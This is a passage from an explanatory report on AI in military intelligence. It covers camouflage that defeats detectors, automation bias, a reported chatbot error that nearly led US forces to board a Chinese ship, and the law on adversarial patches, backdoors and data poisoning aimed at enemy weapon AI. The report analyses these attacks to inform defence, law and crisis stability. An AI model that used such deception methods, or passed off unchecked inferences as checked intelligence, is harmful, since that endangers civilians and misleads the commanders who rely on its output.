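The 90% in the example comes from tests. If engineers tested the detector on 1,000 launchers, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. That margin accounts only for chance in which launchers were tested. It applies to future launchers only if they resemble the tested ones, and an opponent who knows about the detector has a strong reason to make them different. Testing more launchers would narrow the margin but would not make future launchers any more likely to resemble the tested ones.

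Reports from the field may not correct the figure, because analysts rarely check places where the detector reported nothing. If the crews get nets, most of the launchers the detector reports will still be real, so it will seem as accurate as before.

The confidence score does not solve this problem. Suppose that in tests, 90 of every 100 objects that scored 0.9 were launchers and 10 were fuel tankers. The score was well calibrated, because it matched the share that were launchers. If the opponent then adds 90 decoys that also score 0.9, only 90 of the 190 objects are launchers, or 47%. The detector still gives each one 0.9, because it calculates the score from the picture and has no data on how many decoys are in use. The Air Force program described earlier also reported 90% confidence while it was right a quarter of the time.

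Software can flag pictures that differ greatly from the detector's training data, which might alert an analyst to a striped truck that the detector missed. It would help less with a launcher under a net that looks like a hedge, because the training data includes many hedges.

### Do people rely too much on automated advice?

Automation bias is excessive reliance on automated advice. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting advice that deserves trust. Both have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries misidentified friendly aircraft and three people died. The paper attributes the accidents to a chain of human and machine failures, including an error in an automated aid and a habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes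 shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The researchers then gave them a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

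People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. The researchers' model estimated the chance at 25% for this group, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Some of these changes were improvements, so the figures measure the influence of the advice rather than the number of mistakes.

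Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. Among only the trials with wrong advice, and after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task, the figures were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

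This is encouraging, but it does not show that training made the difference. West Point selects its students, and the two surveys took place three years apart. The cadets were also in a course rather than at war, and had no commander waiting for an answer.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they count as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer and there was nothing to change. The study's totals of 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public are close to the roughly 524 and 1,560 easier trials with AI advice that the design would have produced.

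Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. In the experiment, the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is usually sensible in real life, but after an opponent adapts, an old test result may also have little connection with whether the advice is right.

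In the experiments, Kahn and colleagues could measure only errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. Camouflage causes errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the system gave no alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Users of a detector that has worked well for months may therefore be least prepared when an opponent learns to evade it.

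### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the case for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and other outlets have since repeated their account.

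The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii on the ship's manifest (its cargo list). The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

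Commanders treated the report as they would any other. Schuler (2026) adds in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that two of CNN's four sources described armed personnel preparing to board the ship, with military aircraft already in the air. Officials looked closely at the underlying intelligence only then. They found that the conclusion had come from a chatbot and stopped the operation, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

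CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that nobody has disclosed what checks the report passed before it reached the people planning the operation. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The whole story rests on four anonymous sources, and the many articles about it do not independently confirm it.

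The chatbot made the error unaided, and nothing in these accounts suggests that China or anyone else planted false information. But the case shows how readers can lose sight of a weak source. At the first step, a careful reader could have seen that a chatbot had drawn an inference from a cargo list. After the second step, the same inference had the layout and wording of reports that people had written and checked, which its readers had learned to trust. An opponent who planted a false manifest could benefit from the same process.

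The claim also deserved suspicion because it was so unusual. As in the search for backdoors, even an accurate method can produce mostly false alarms when its target is rare. If one ship in 10,000 carried such components, and a chatbot recognised 99% of those ships but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others, a flagged ship would have only a 9% chance of carrying them.

Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools and safety rules, and have no single standard for checking the tools' output. CNN's sources also said that the technology pressured analysts to work faster and that younger analysts were more likely to trust it without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. The Maritime Executive reports that similar errors had happened before, which may partly reflect how much people use these tools.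 TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people have used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, entering tens of millions of prompts in five months. At that volume, even one serious error in 10,000 answers would mean thousands of serious errors.

Better individual judgement might have stopped the analyst, but Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation can also be at fault. If its procedures require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, someone who follows them will make mistakes even without personal bias.

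### Methods for detecting deception

Intelligence services worked on deception long before they had AI. Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who studied the psychology of analysis, argued in 1981 that deception succeeds most easily when it supports what the victim already believes. People fit new evidence into their existing view and are slow to notice when it conflicts. Heuer did not think general suspicion was the answer. An analyst who suspects deception everywhere will throw out good information, and can treat any lack of evidence for a deception as a sign of the deceiver's skill.

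Heuer's remedy was a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists all the reasonable explanations, including deception, and records in a table how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence that fits all of them equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help the analyst choose between them. The analyst then looks for the explanation with the least evidence against it, and checks whether the answer would change if one important piece of evidence were false.

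In the launcher example, the explanations might be that the area is empty, that it contains an uncamouflaged launcher, or that it contains a camouflaged one. If the AI system detects nothing, that counts strongly against an uncamouflaged launcher but only weakly against a camouflaged one. Fresh tyre tracks that end at a hedge would count against the area being empty.

In a 1982 essay, Barton Whaley, an American historian of deception, divided every deception into hiding something real and showing something false. He later argued that an imitation always either lacks a feature that the original has or has one that the original lacks. An inflatable launcher, for example, may leave no deep tracks and have no warm engine, and it may need a fan to keep it full of air. Finding the difference takes a sensor that can record it and someone who knows to look. A detector trained only on the outlines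 of launchers will not flag missing tracks.

Heuer and Randolph Pherson later published four checklists of questions about deception, with abbreviations for names.

| Checklist | What the analyst asks | In the launcher example |
|---|---|---|
| MOM (motive, opportunity and means) | Does the opponent have a reason and the ability to deceive? | Does the brigade know about the drone, and does it have nets or decoys? |
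| POP (past opposition practices) | Has it done this before? | Did earlier strikes hit decoys? |
| MOSES (manipulability of sources) | Could it control or corrupt the source? | Can crews see or hear the drone coming? |
| EVE (evaluation of evidence) | Do independent sources agree? | Do radio intercepts or tracks conflict with the empty picture? |

The first three checklists help an analyst estimate how likely a countermeasure is. The probability calculation requires this estimate, and the detector cannot supply it. Frank Stech and Christopher Elsaesser, of the American research organisation MITRE, linked the two approaches in the 2000s by combining competing hypotheses with a network of probabilities. Their method required analysts to estimate how probable each piece of evidence would be if the opponent had arranged it.

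There is little evidence that these methods make analysts more accurate. In 2018, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami asked two groups of intelligence analysts to estimate probabilities. The group trained in the analysis of competing hypotheses was better at judging which information was useful, but its estimates were slightly less accurate than those of the untrained group. Correcting the estimates so that they added up to 100%, and then averaging them across analysts, cut the error by 61%. The task did not involve a deceptive opponent, so the study does not show whether the method helps to detect deception. It does suggest that analysts should record their probability estimates and use a program to correct and average them.

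### Does AI make human judgement more valuable?

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes good data and human judgement more valuable. They say AI makes prediction cheaper, and define prediction as filling in missing information from data. A decision also needs good data and judgement, which they define as deciding what matters and how bad each kind of mistake would be. When one ingredient of a product becomes cheaper, the things used with it become more valuable, as cheap coffee increases the demand for milk.

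A detector can estimate how likely it is that a picture contains a launcher, but someone still has to decide whether a 14% chance justifies another flight. That depends on what the launcher could hit and where else the drone could go. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work best where data is good and the goal is clear, as in some logistics, and they warn against using it too early where data is poor. They also expect opponents to attack data and judgement because both have become so important, and every countermeasure in the launcher example attacks data.

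Human judgement is not necessarily reliable either. In 1944 the Allies ran Operation Fortitude to convince Germany that the main invasion of France would come near Calais instead of in Normandy. They invented an army group in south-east England under General Patton, with false radio traffic, dummy landing craft and reports from double agents. German analysts credited the Allies with nearly 80 divisions in Britain when they had about 50. Three days after the landings in Normandy, the double agent Juan Pujol, known to the British as Garbo, reported that they were a diversion. Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks and awarded Pujol the Iron Cross.

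The German analysts were experienced and had several kinds of source, all of which agreed. But the British controlled the German spy network in Britain and produced the false radio traffic, so the agreement between the two added little evidence. The story also matched what German commanders already expected, since Calais is the closest part of France to England. Some historians think German intelligence officers inflated the number of divisions for reasons of their own, so the Allies may not deserve all the credit. Israeli officers before 7 October 2023 and American analysts before India's nuclear tests also had genuine warning signs, but explained them away or missed them.

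AI would probably have accepted the false divisions too if it had learned from the same agents and radio traffic. Human review of an AI assessment is therefore useful mainly when the reviewer has information that the opponent does not control. A reviewer who looks at the original video may recognise a truck that paint has hidden from the detector. One who sees only the detector's map or a language model's summary adds little. Practice may also help, and Chinese officers have proposed war games in which commanders must learn to reject bad advice from AI.

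### American and British standards

The main American standard for written intelligence analysis is Intelligence Community Directive 203, from 2015. It requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, and it lists possible denial and deception among the factors to consider. They must also explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. These rules apply whether a person or a machine produced the evidence, so analysts who rely on a chatbot's inference should describe the chatbot's quality and credibility as they would any other source's.

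In 2020, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published a separate AI ethics framework that covers more technical questions. Its users should record a system's purpose, tests, versions and known limits, decide where a person must exercise judgement, and review the system regularly. The framework is a guide for people who buy, build or use AI and does not prescribe how an analyst should word a report.

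In Britain, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment sets common standards for analysts across government, including a scale that links words such as "unlikely" to ranges of probability. A 2024 study by the Alan Turing Institute, which two British intelligence organisations commissioned, examined how to tell senior officials about uncertainty in assessments that use AI. It recommended keeping the main text clear to readers without technical training and making details of the system's performance and limits available to those who want them. It also called for training and for official guidance on how to communicate this uncertainty.

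The assumption about camouflage changes which term an analyst should use on both countries' scales. Under the American directive, a 4% probability that a launcher is there is "almost no chance", 14% is "very unlikely" and 21% is "unlikely". On the British scale, 4% is a "remote chance" and 14% is "highly unlikely", while 21% falls in a gap between two terms. An analyst who forgets about the nets will therefore report the wrong term as well as the wrong probability, and the reader will have no way to notice.

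### What an assessment should state

A reader can judge an AI-based assessment only if it gives the assumptions behind its conclusion, and a single probability can hide them. The essay in Head Topics imagines an AI that combined the differing views of President Obama's advisers in 2011 on whether Osama bin Laden was in a house in Pakistan, and reported a probability of 63.7%. The figure would have looked precise, but the reader would not have seen what the advisers disagreed about.

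For the launcher, a short assessment might read:

> A launcher is very unlikely to be in this area (about 14%). We began with a 30% estimate based on past use of the area. The detector found nothing in video from one drone pass on 4 June. It was last updated in March and found 90% of launchers in tests in April, but the tests did not include the nets that this brigade may have received in May. We assume an even chance of nets, and that they would cut detection to 40%. The probability of a launcher would be 4% without nets and 21% with them. No radar or signals sensor covered the area. An analyst viewed the full video and saw no fresh tracks.

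The statement includes the date of the tests because accuracy may have changed since then, and the date of the last update so that the reader can tell whether the tests cover the current version. It also lists the sensors that were not observing. The last sentence shows that a person checked the original material, although the 14% does not yet account for the absence of tracks. The analyst could lower the figure for that reason, but would have to justify the size of the reduction.

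The analyst can also state what would change the decision. Suppose the commander will search again unless the probability is below 10%. With a 5% false alarm rate, one pass with no detection brings the probability below 10% only if the detector still finds at least 75% of launchers. The commander therefore needs to know only whether the nets could plausibly have pushed the detection rate below 75%. If a test on a netted truck could answer that in an afternoon, it may be more useful than another flight.

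An assessment that relies on a language model should name the model and the documents it used, separate information in the documents from the model's inferences, and mark any important claim that rests on a single source. It should also state whether a person has read the original documents. Such an assessment of the Chinese ship would have told commanders, before any aircraft took off, that the nuclear cargo was a chatbot's inference and whether anyone had checked it against the manifest.

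## What are the legal limits, and the dangers to civilians and in crises?

Armed forces may lawfully use most of the methods described so far against an opponent's AI. They may not pretend to be civilians, medics or other protected people in order to kill, and they must take some care to protect civilians whom a deception could endanger. No treaty deals specifically with countermeasures against AI, so lawyers apply rules written with human soldiers in mind, and they disagree about the results. In a crisis between nuclear powers, deception could protect the missiles that deter an attack or create false signs that an attack has begun.

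### Ruses, perfidy and precautions

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that most countries have joined, though not the United States or Israel. It permits ruses of war, which are tricks that mislead an enemy without breaking any other rule. CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples.

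Perfidy means inviting an enemy's trust with a false claim to legal protection, intending to betray that trust. The protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy in this way. The usual example is a soldier who pretends to surrender and then shoots. The ban exists because soldiers who have seen this happen may fire on people who really are surrendering.

The protocol also requires a force to do everything feasible before an attack to check that the target is military and to reduce harm to civilians. Under the proportionality rule, the force must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Even when it is not attacking, a force must take constant care to spare civilians and, where feasible, keep its equipment away from populated areas. These duties still apply if the enemy breaks the rules.

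### When does a countermeasure count as an attack?

The rule of proportionality and the most detailed rules on precautions bind only the side that is attacking. If an opponent's trick makes an AI weapon fire at civilians, each side could claim that the other was the attacker. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) proposes a way to decide which side was.

Articles of War's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024) begins with a fictional massacre. An occupying army guards a town with AI-controlled guns. Its enemy hands out toy turtles at the market, each with a pattern that the guns' software classifies as a rifle, and the guns shoot the people carrying the turtles. Athalye and colleagues had made a real turtle of this kind in their laboratory.

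The protocol defines an attack as an act of violence, and handing out a toy is not violent in itself. But lawyers already treat a cyber operation as an attack if its user intends or should expect it to cause death, injury or damage. Kwik applies the same test to countermeasures against AI, so handing out the toy would count as an attack if the person doing it intended or should have expected such harm.

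| What the user wants the AI to do (Kwik) | Is the countermeasure an attack? |
|---|---|
| Strike its owner's forces | Yes |
| Strike civilians | Yes |
| Waste its fire on anything else | Yes, if the user could reasonably foresee harm |
| Make more errors of any kind | Yes, if the user could reasonably foresee harm |
| Miss the user's forces | No, though a broader reading would include serious damage to the owner's military capacity |

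If a countermeasure is an attack, its user has all the duties of an attacker. For example, someone who plants a backdoor that turns an enemy's guns on its own troops must consider who else is nearby, and should trigger it when few civilians are present. If the countermeasure isn't an attack, the user doesn't have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. But the duty to take constant care to spare civilians still forbids a trick that would obviously make a weapon fire into a crowded street.

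Poisoning training data is less likely to count as an attack, because the poisoner rarely knows where or when the owner will use the model. Using a backdoor is the most likely to count, because the user chooses when to trigger it and largely controls the result.

The AI's owner must still test and monitor its systems, protect them against known countermeasures and intervene if they begin to endanger civilians. Kwik limits these duties to countermeasures that the owner could foresee and identify. A commander who uses a model trained on unchecked web data is therefore easier to blame than one whose careful checks missed a sophisticated backdoor.

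Under the Oslo Manual, a non-binding 2020 text by a group of legal experts, someone who interferes with a weapon takes on an attacker's duties if they choose its targets, or intend it to hit civilians or fire indiscriminately. If they merely foresee that it will fire indiscriminately, they may breach the duty of care but do not become the attacker. Kwik thinks they should count as the attacker in that case too, because even a careful owner of the weapon may be unable to see a pattern designed to be invisible to people.

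It would be hard to prove after an incident what the user foresaw. Kwik suggests inferring this from the design of the countermeasure, but the owner may be the only one with the necessary records, and the user can quickly remove a printed pattern. The test is therefore more useful to a commander who wants to obey the law than to a court.

In *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, Corn (2026), a former US Army lawyer, doubts that corrupting an enemy's decisions amounts to controlling its weapons, and warns that treating it as control might relieve the enemy of its own duty to take precautions.

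### A pattern that hides a tank

A pattern that only stops a detector from recognising a tank is legally close to ordinary camouflage, which the protocol expressly allows. It is normally not an attack under Kwik's test. Even on the broader reading, the user's extra duties would be light, because a weapon that fails to detect a tank is less likely to fire at all.

The legal answer could change if the pattern had side effects. In digital tests by Hartnett and colleagues, patches caused many false detections and only sometimes hid real objects. If a crew knew that its pattern did this and used it in a town against a weapon that fired without human approval, harm to civilians would be foreseeable. Location also matters, because a tank hidden beside an apartment block may endanger the residents even if its paint is lawful.

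### A pattern that makes a tank look like a civilian vehicle

In the simulation by Aurdal and colleagues described earlier, patches made a classifier label military ships as civilian. Suppose a tank crew uses a similar pattern, an enemy drone's software labels the tank a civilian lorry, and the drone flies on. If the crew only escapes, the protocol's main ban on perfidy does not apply, because the crew has not killed, injured or captured anyone. If the crew uses the chance to kill enemy soldiers, lawyers disagree on two points.

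Lawyers disagree about whether disguising military equipment as a civilian object is perfidy. In *No, Disguising Military Equipment As Civilian Objects to Help Kill Isn’t Perfidy* (Just Security, 2015), Kevin Heller argues that it is not. He notes that soldiers may lawfully ambush an enemy from behind a parked car or, under certain conditions, lay mines beneath a city street, although both make something dangerous look harmless. Heller was answering Rogier Bartels, who thinks that a soldier who sees an ordinary civilian car should be able to trust that it will not be used to attack him.

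Official texts give Bartels some support. The US military's law of war manual lists "feigning civilian status and then attacking" as perfidy, and a group of experts on air warfare reached the same view about military aircraft disguised as civilian ones, according to Just Security. As Price (2020) points out, civilians need no special emblem to be protected from attack, so a ban limited to false emblems would not cover attackers who pose as civilians without one.

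States often use civilian objects to deceive. In June 2025 Ukraine hid drones in wooden cabins on Russian cargo trucks, drove them close to four air bases and launched them at military aircraft. Articles of War's *Operation Spider Web and Instrumentalizing Civilian Objects* (2025) finds the law surprisingly permissive about using civilian objects this way, although a truck becomes a lawful target once an army uses it to fight.

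The other dispute is whether anyone can betray a machine's trust. In 2024 Kwik preferred the view that the rule against perfidy protects human trust, since a model only carries out its programming. On that view, the case for calling the deception perfidy would be stronger if the false label also led a human operator to cancel a strike.

Two years later, Kwik, White and Velenczei took a broader view in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2026). They argue that a system relies on a false signal if the signal makes it hold its fire as the law requires. Their example is a convoy of robot vehicles that broadcasts medical codes, passes an AI check and then releases drones that kill people. If this were lawful, the armies whose AI most reliably spared ambulances would be the easiest to attack, which would give them a reason to make their AI less careful.

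This concern for civilians is a good reason to prefer the broader view, but it rests on the rule's purpose, while the rule's wording refers to belief and confidence. Intent would also be hard to prove, because a crew might know that a pattern stops the drone from attacking without knowing whether the software now classifies the target as a lorry, a bush or a Red Cross vehicle.

### A pattern that diverts a weapon

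Lawyers agree that deliberately steering a weapon into civilians is unlawful. They disagree about diverting a weapon only to keep it away from its target. Britain did this in the Second World War, when it fed Germany false reports that led the Germans to bomb residential areas instead of their intended targets.

William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, calls merely deflecting a weapon a parry. In Articles of War's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), he writes that a parry is hard to describe as an act of violence, so the side that fired the weapon remains the attacker. He calls these thoughts preliminary, and considers the case for treating the defender as the attacker much stronger when the defender takes full control of the weapon and uses it.

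Maxime Nijs takes the opposite view in *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026). Nijs imagines a state that jams drones heading for its military headquarters, one of which then hits an apartment building, killing people. Nijs argues that the jamming was an attack on the drones because the defender could foresee that some would crash. The defender therefore had to weigh the risk of incidental deaths beforehand and consider safer methods, such as shooting the drones down. The side that launched the drones need not count the harm caused by the jamming, but may have to fit backup navigation where feasible.

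The same reasoning would apply to a decoy that attracts an AI-guided drone. A decoy in an empty field puts few civilians at risk, but someone who places one beside a school can foresee the danger and, on Kwik's and Nijs's view, has an attacker's duties. On Boothby's view, the user may not be an attacker, but the duty of constant care would still be a strong reason not to put the decoy there.

Diverted weapons have already reached countries outside a war. On 7 May 2026 three Ukrainian drones crossed from Russia into Latvia, and one exploded at an oil storage site. Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had deliberately diverted them with electronic warfare. In *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (Just Security), Schmitt and Klonowska mention another possibility, that jamming left a drone to rely on onboard AI, which mistook the Latvian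 site for a similar Russian one. Nobody has shown publicly which explanation is right.

They conclude that Russia violated Latvia's sovereignty either way, because a violation of sovereignty does not require intent. Whether Russia also used force against Latvia depends on what it intended or knowingly risked. JURIST's *Romania dispatch* (2026) describes a Ukrainian sea drone that, according to Ukraine, reached Constanța after Russian jamming, and says the law on who is responsible is unsettled.

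### Can AI find hidden nuclear missiles?

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to retaliate after being attacked. States protect their missiles by putting them in hardened silos, moving them on trucks or hiding them in submarines. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that accurate weapons have made silos easier to destroy, while better sensors and data processing are making mobile missiles easier to find. A state that fears losing its missiles might disperse them early in a crisis, or launch them before they are destroyed.

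A small improvement in detection can matter a great deal. Suppose a state has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is

0.90⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

If an attacker had a 90% chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, five would survive on average, which may be enough to deter the attack. If the chance against each launcher rose to 99%, the chance that none survived would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

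Some historical evidence supports this concern. Austin Long and Brendan Green found in 2015 that the United States tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles during the Cold War more successfully than many scholars had assumed. In 2020 Wu Riqiang modelled a first strike on China and concluded that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured. China had relied on its opponents' uncertainty about whether a strike would succeed. Nobody has attempted such a strike, so Wu's conclusion rests on the model alone.

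Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, responds to this argument in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). AI can help a state search for an opponent's missiles, but it can also help the opponent plan deceptions, coordinate decoys and generate false signals. Geist expects that this could thicken the fog of war instead of clearing it.

In the same example, suppose the state adds 200 decoys that the attacker cannot distinguish from launchers, and the attacker has 100 weapons that never miss. Even if the attacker finds all 250 objects, it can destroy only 100, so 30 real launchers survive on average. But if a better detector rejects 90% of the decoys and none of the launchers, only 70 objects remain and the attacker can destroy them all. Lieber and Press's conclusion and Geist's therefore both depend on how well a detector can recognise decoys made to deceive it. No public test has measured this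 for nuclear missiles.

The best evidence from war, most of it old, favours concealment. In 1991 coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, and special operations forces claimed about 20 more. A study commissioned by the US Air Force later concluded that most, and perhaps all, of these targets were decoys, tanker trucks or other objects. Sensors have improved greatly since then, yet analysts in 2026 thought Iran still had 100 to 200 launchers after weeks of attack. Those launchers carried conventional missiles, and the United States and Israel could keep hunting them for weeks. But an attacker trying to prevent nuclear retaliation would have to destroy nearly all of the enemy's nuclear forces at once, including any submarines at sea.

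Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani similarly argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that even very capable AI was unlikely to end mutual deterrence, partly because an attacker would need near-perfect success and its opponent could respond with countermeasures. Their argument is also based on reasoning from known technology, not on a test.

### How deception could steady or worsen a crisis

Deception can stabilize a crisis if it convinces each side that a first strike would leave some of the enemy's missiles intact. Each side then has less reason to attack, because it doubts its own detections, and less reason to launch early, because it trusts its decoys to protect its missiles.

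That benefit disappears if the missiles' owner believes the enemy can see through the deception. In a 2018 RAND study based on workshops with experts, Geist and Andrew Lohn warned that AI could be destabilising merely because people thought it was effective. Secrecy makes this worse, since neither side can show how good its detector is without helping the other to defeat it. A leader could also make the opposite mistake, trusting a detector that decoys have fooled and launching an attack.

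False warnings are a separate danger. In November 1979 American warning computers showed a large Soviet attack because a training scenario had entered the live system. Officers checked the original sensor data and found no attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be false.

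No opponent caused either warning, and none is known to have caused the false report about a Chinese ship. It is therefore an inference that an opponent, or a third party hoping to start a war, could cause a false warning by deceiving AI, but a reasonable one, because the computers of 1979 already displayed false data convincingly. A generated picture of launchers leaving their base might be less persuasive than a radar track, but it could make a commander more willing to believe a false track that arrived soon afterwards.

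Deception can also help an attacker reach nuclear forces. Ukraine's hidden drones struck Russian aircraft, including bombers that Russia would use in a nuclear war. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but a single case does not show how a state that already expected a nuclear attack would react to the same surprise.

These dangers depend partly on what a decoy imitates. An inflatable launcher parked in a forest makes a first strike harder to plan without suggesting that a launch is near. If the same decoy is moved to a firing site and imitates the radio traffic that precedes a launch, it might draw attention from the real missiles, but it could also convince enemy commanders that they have only minutes to act.
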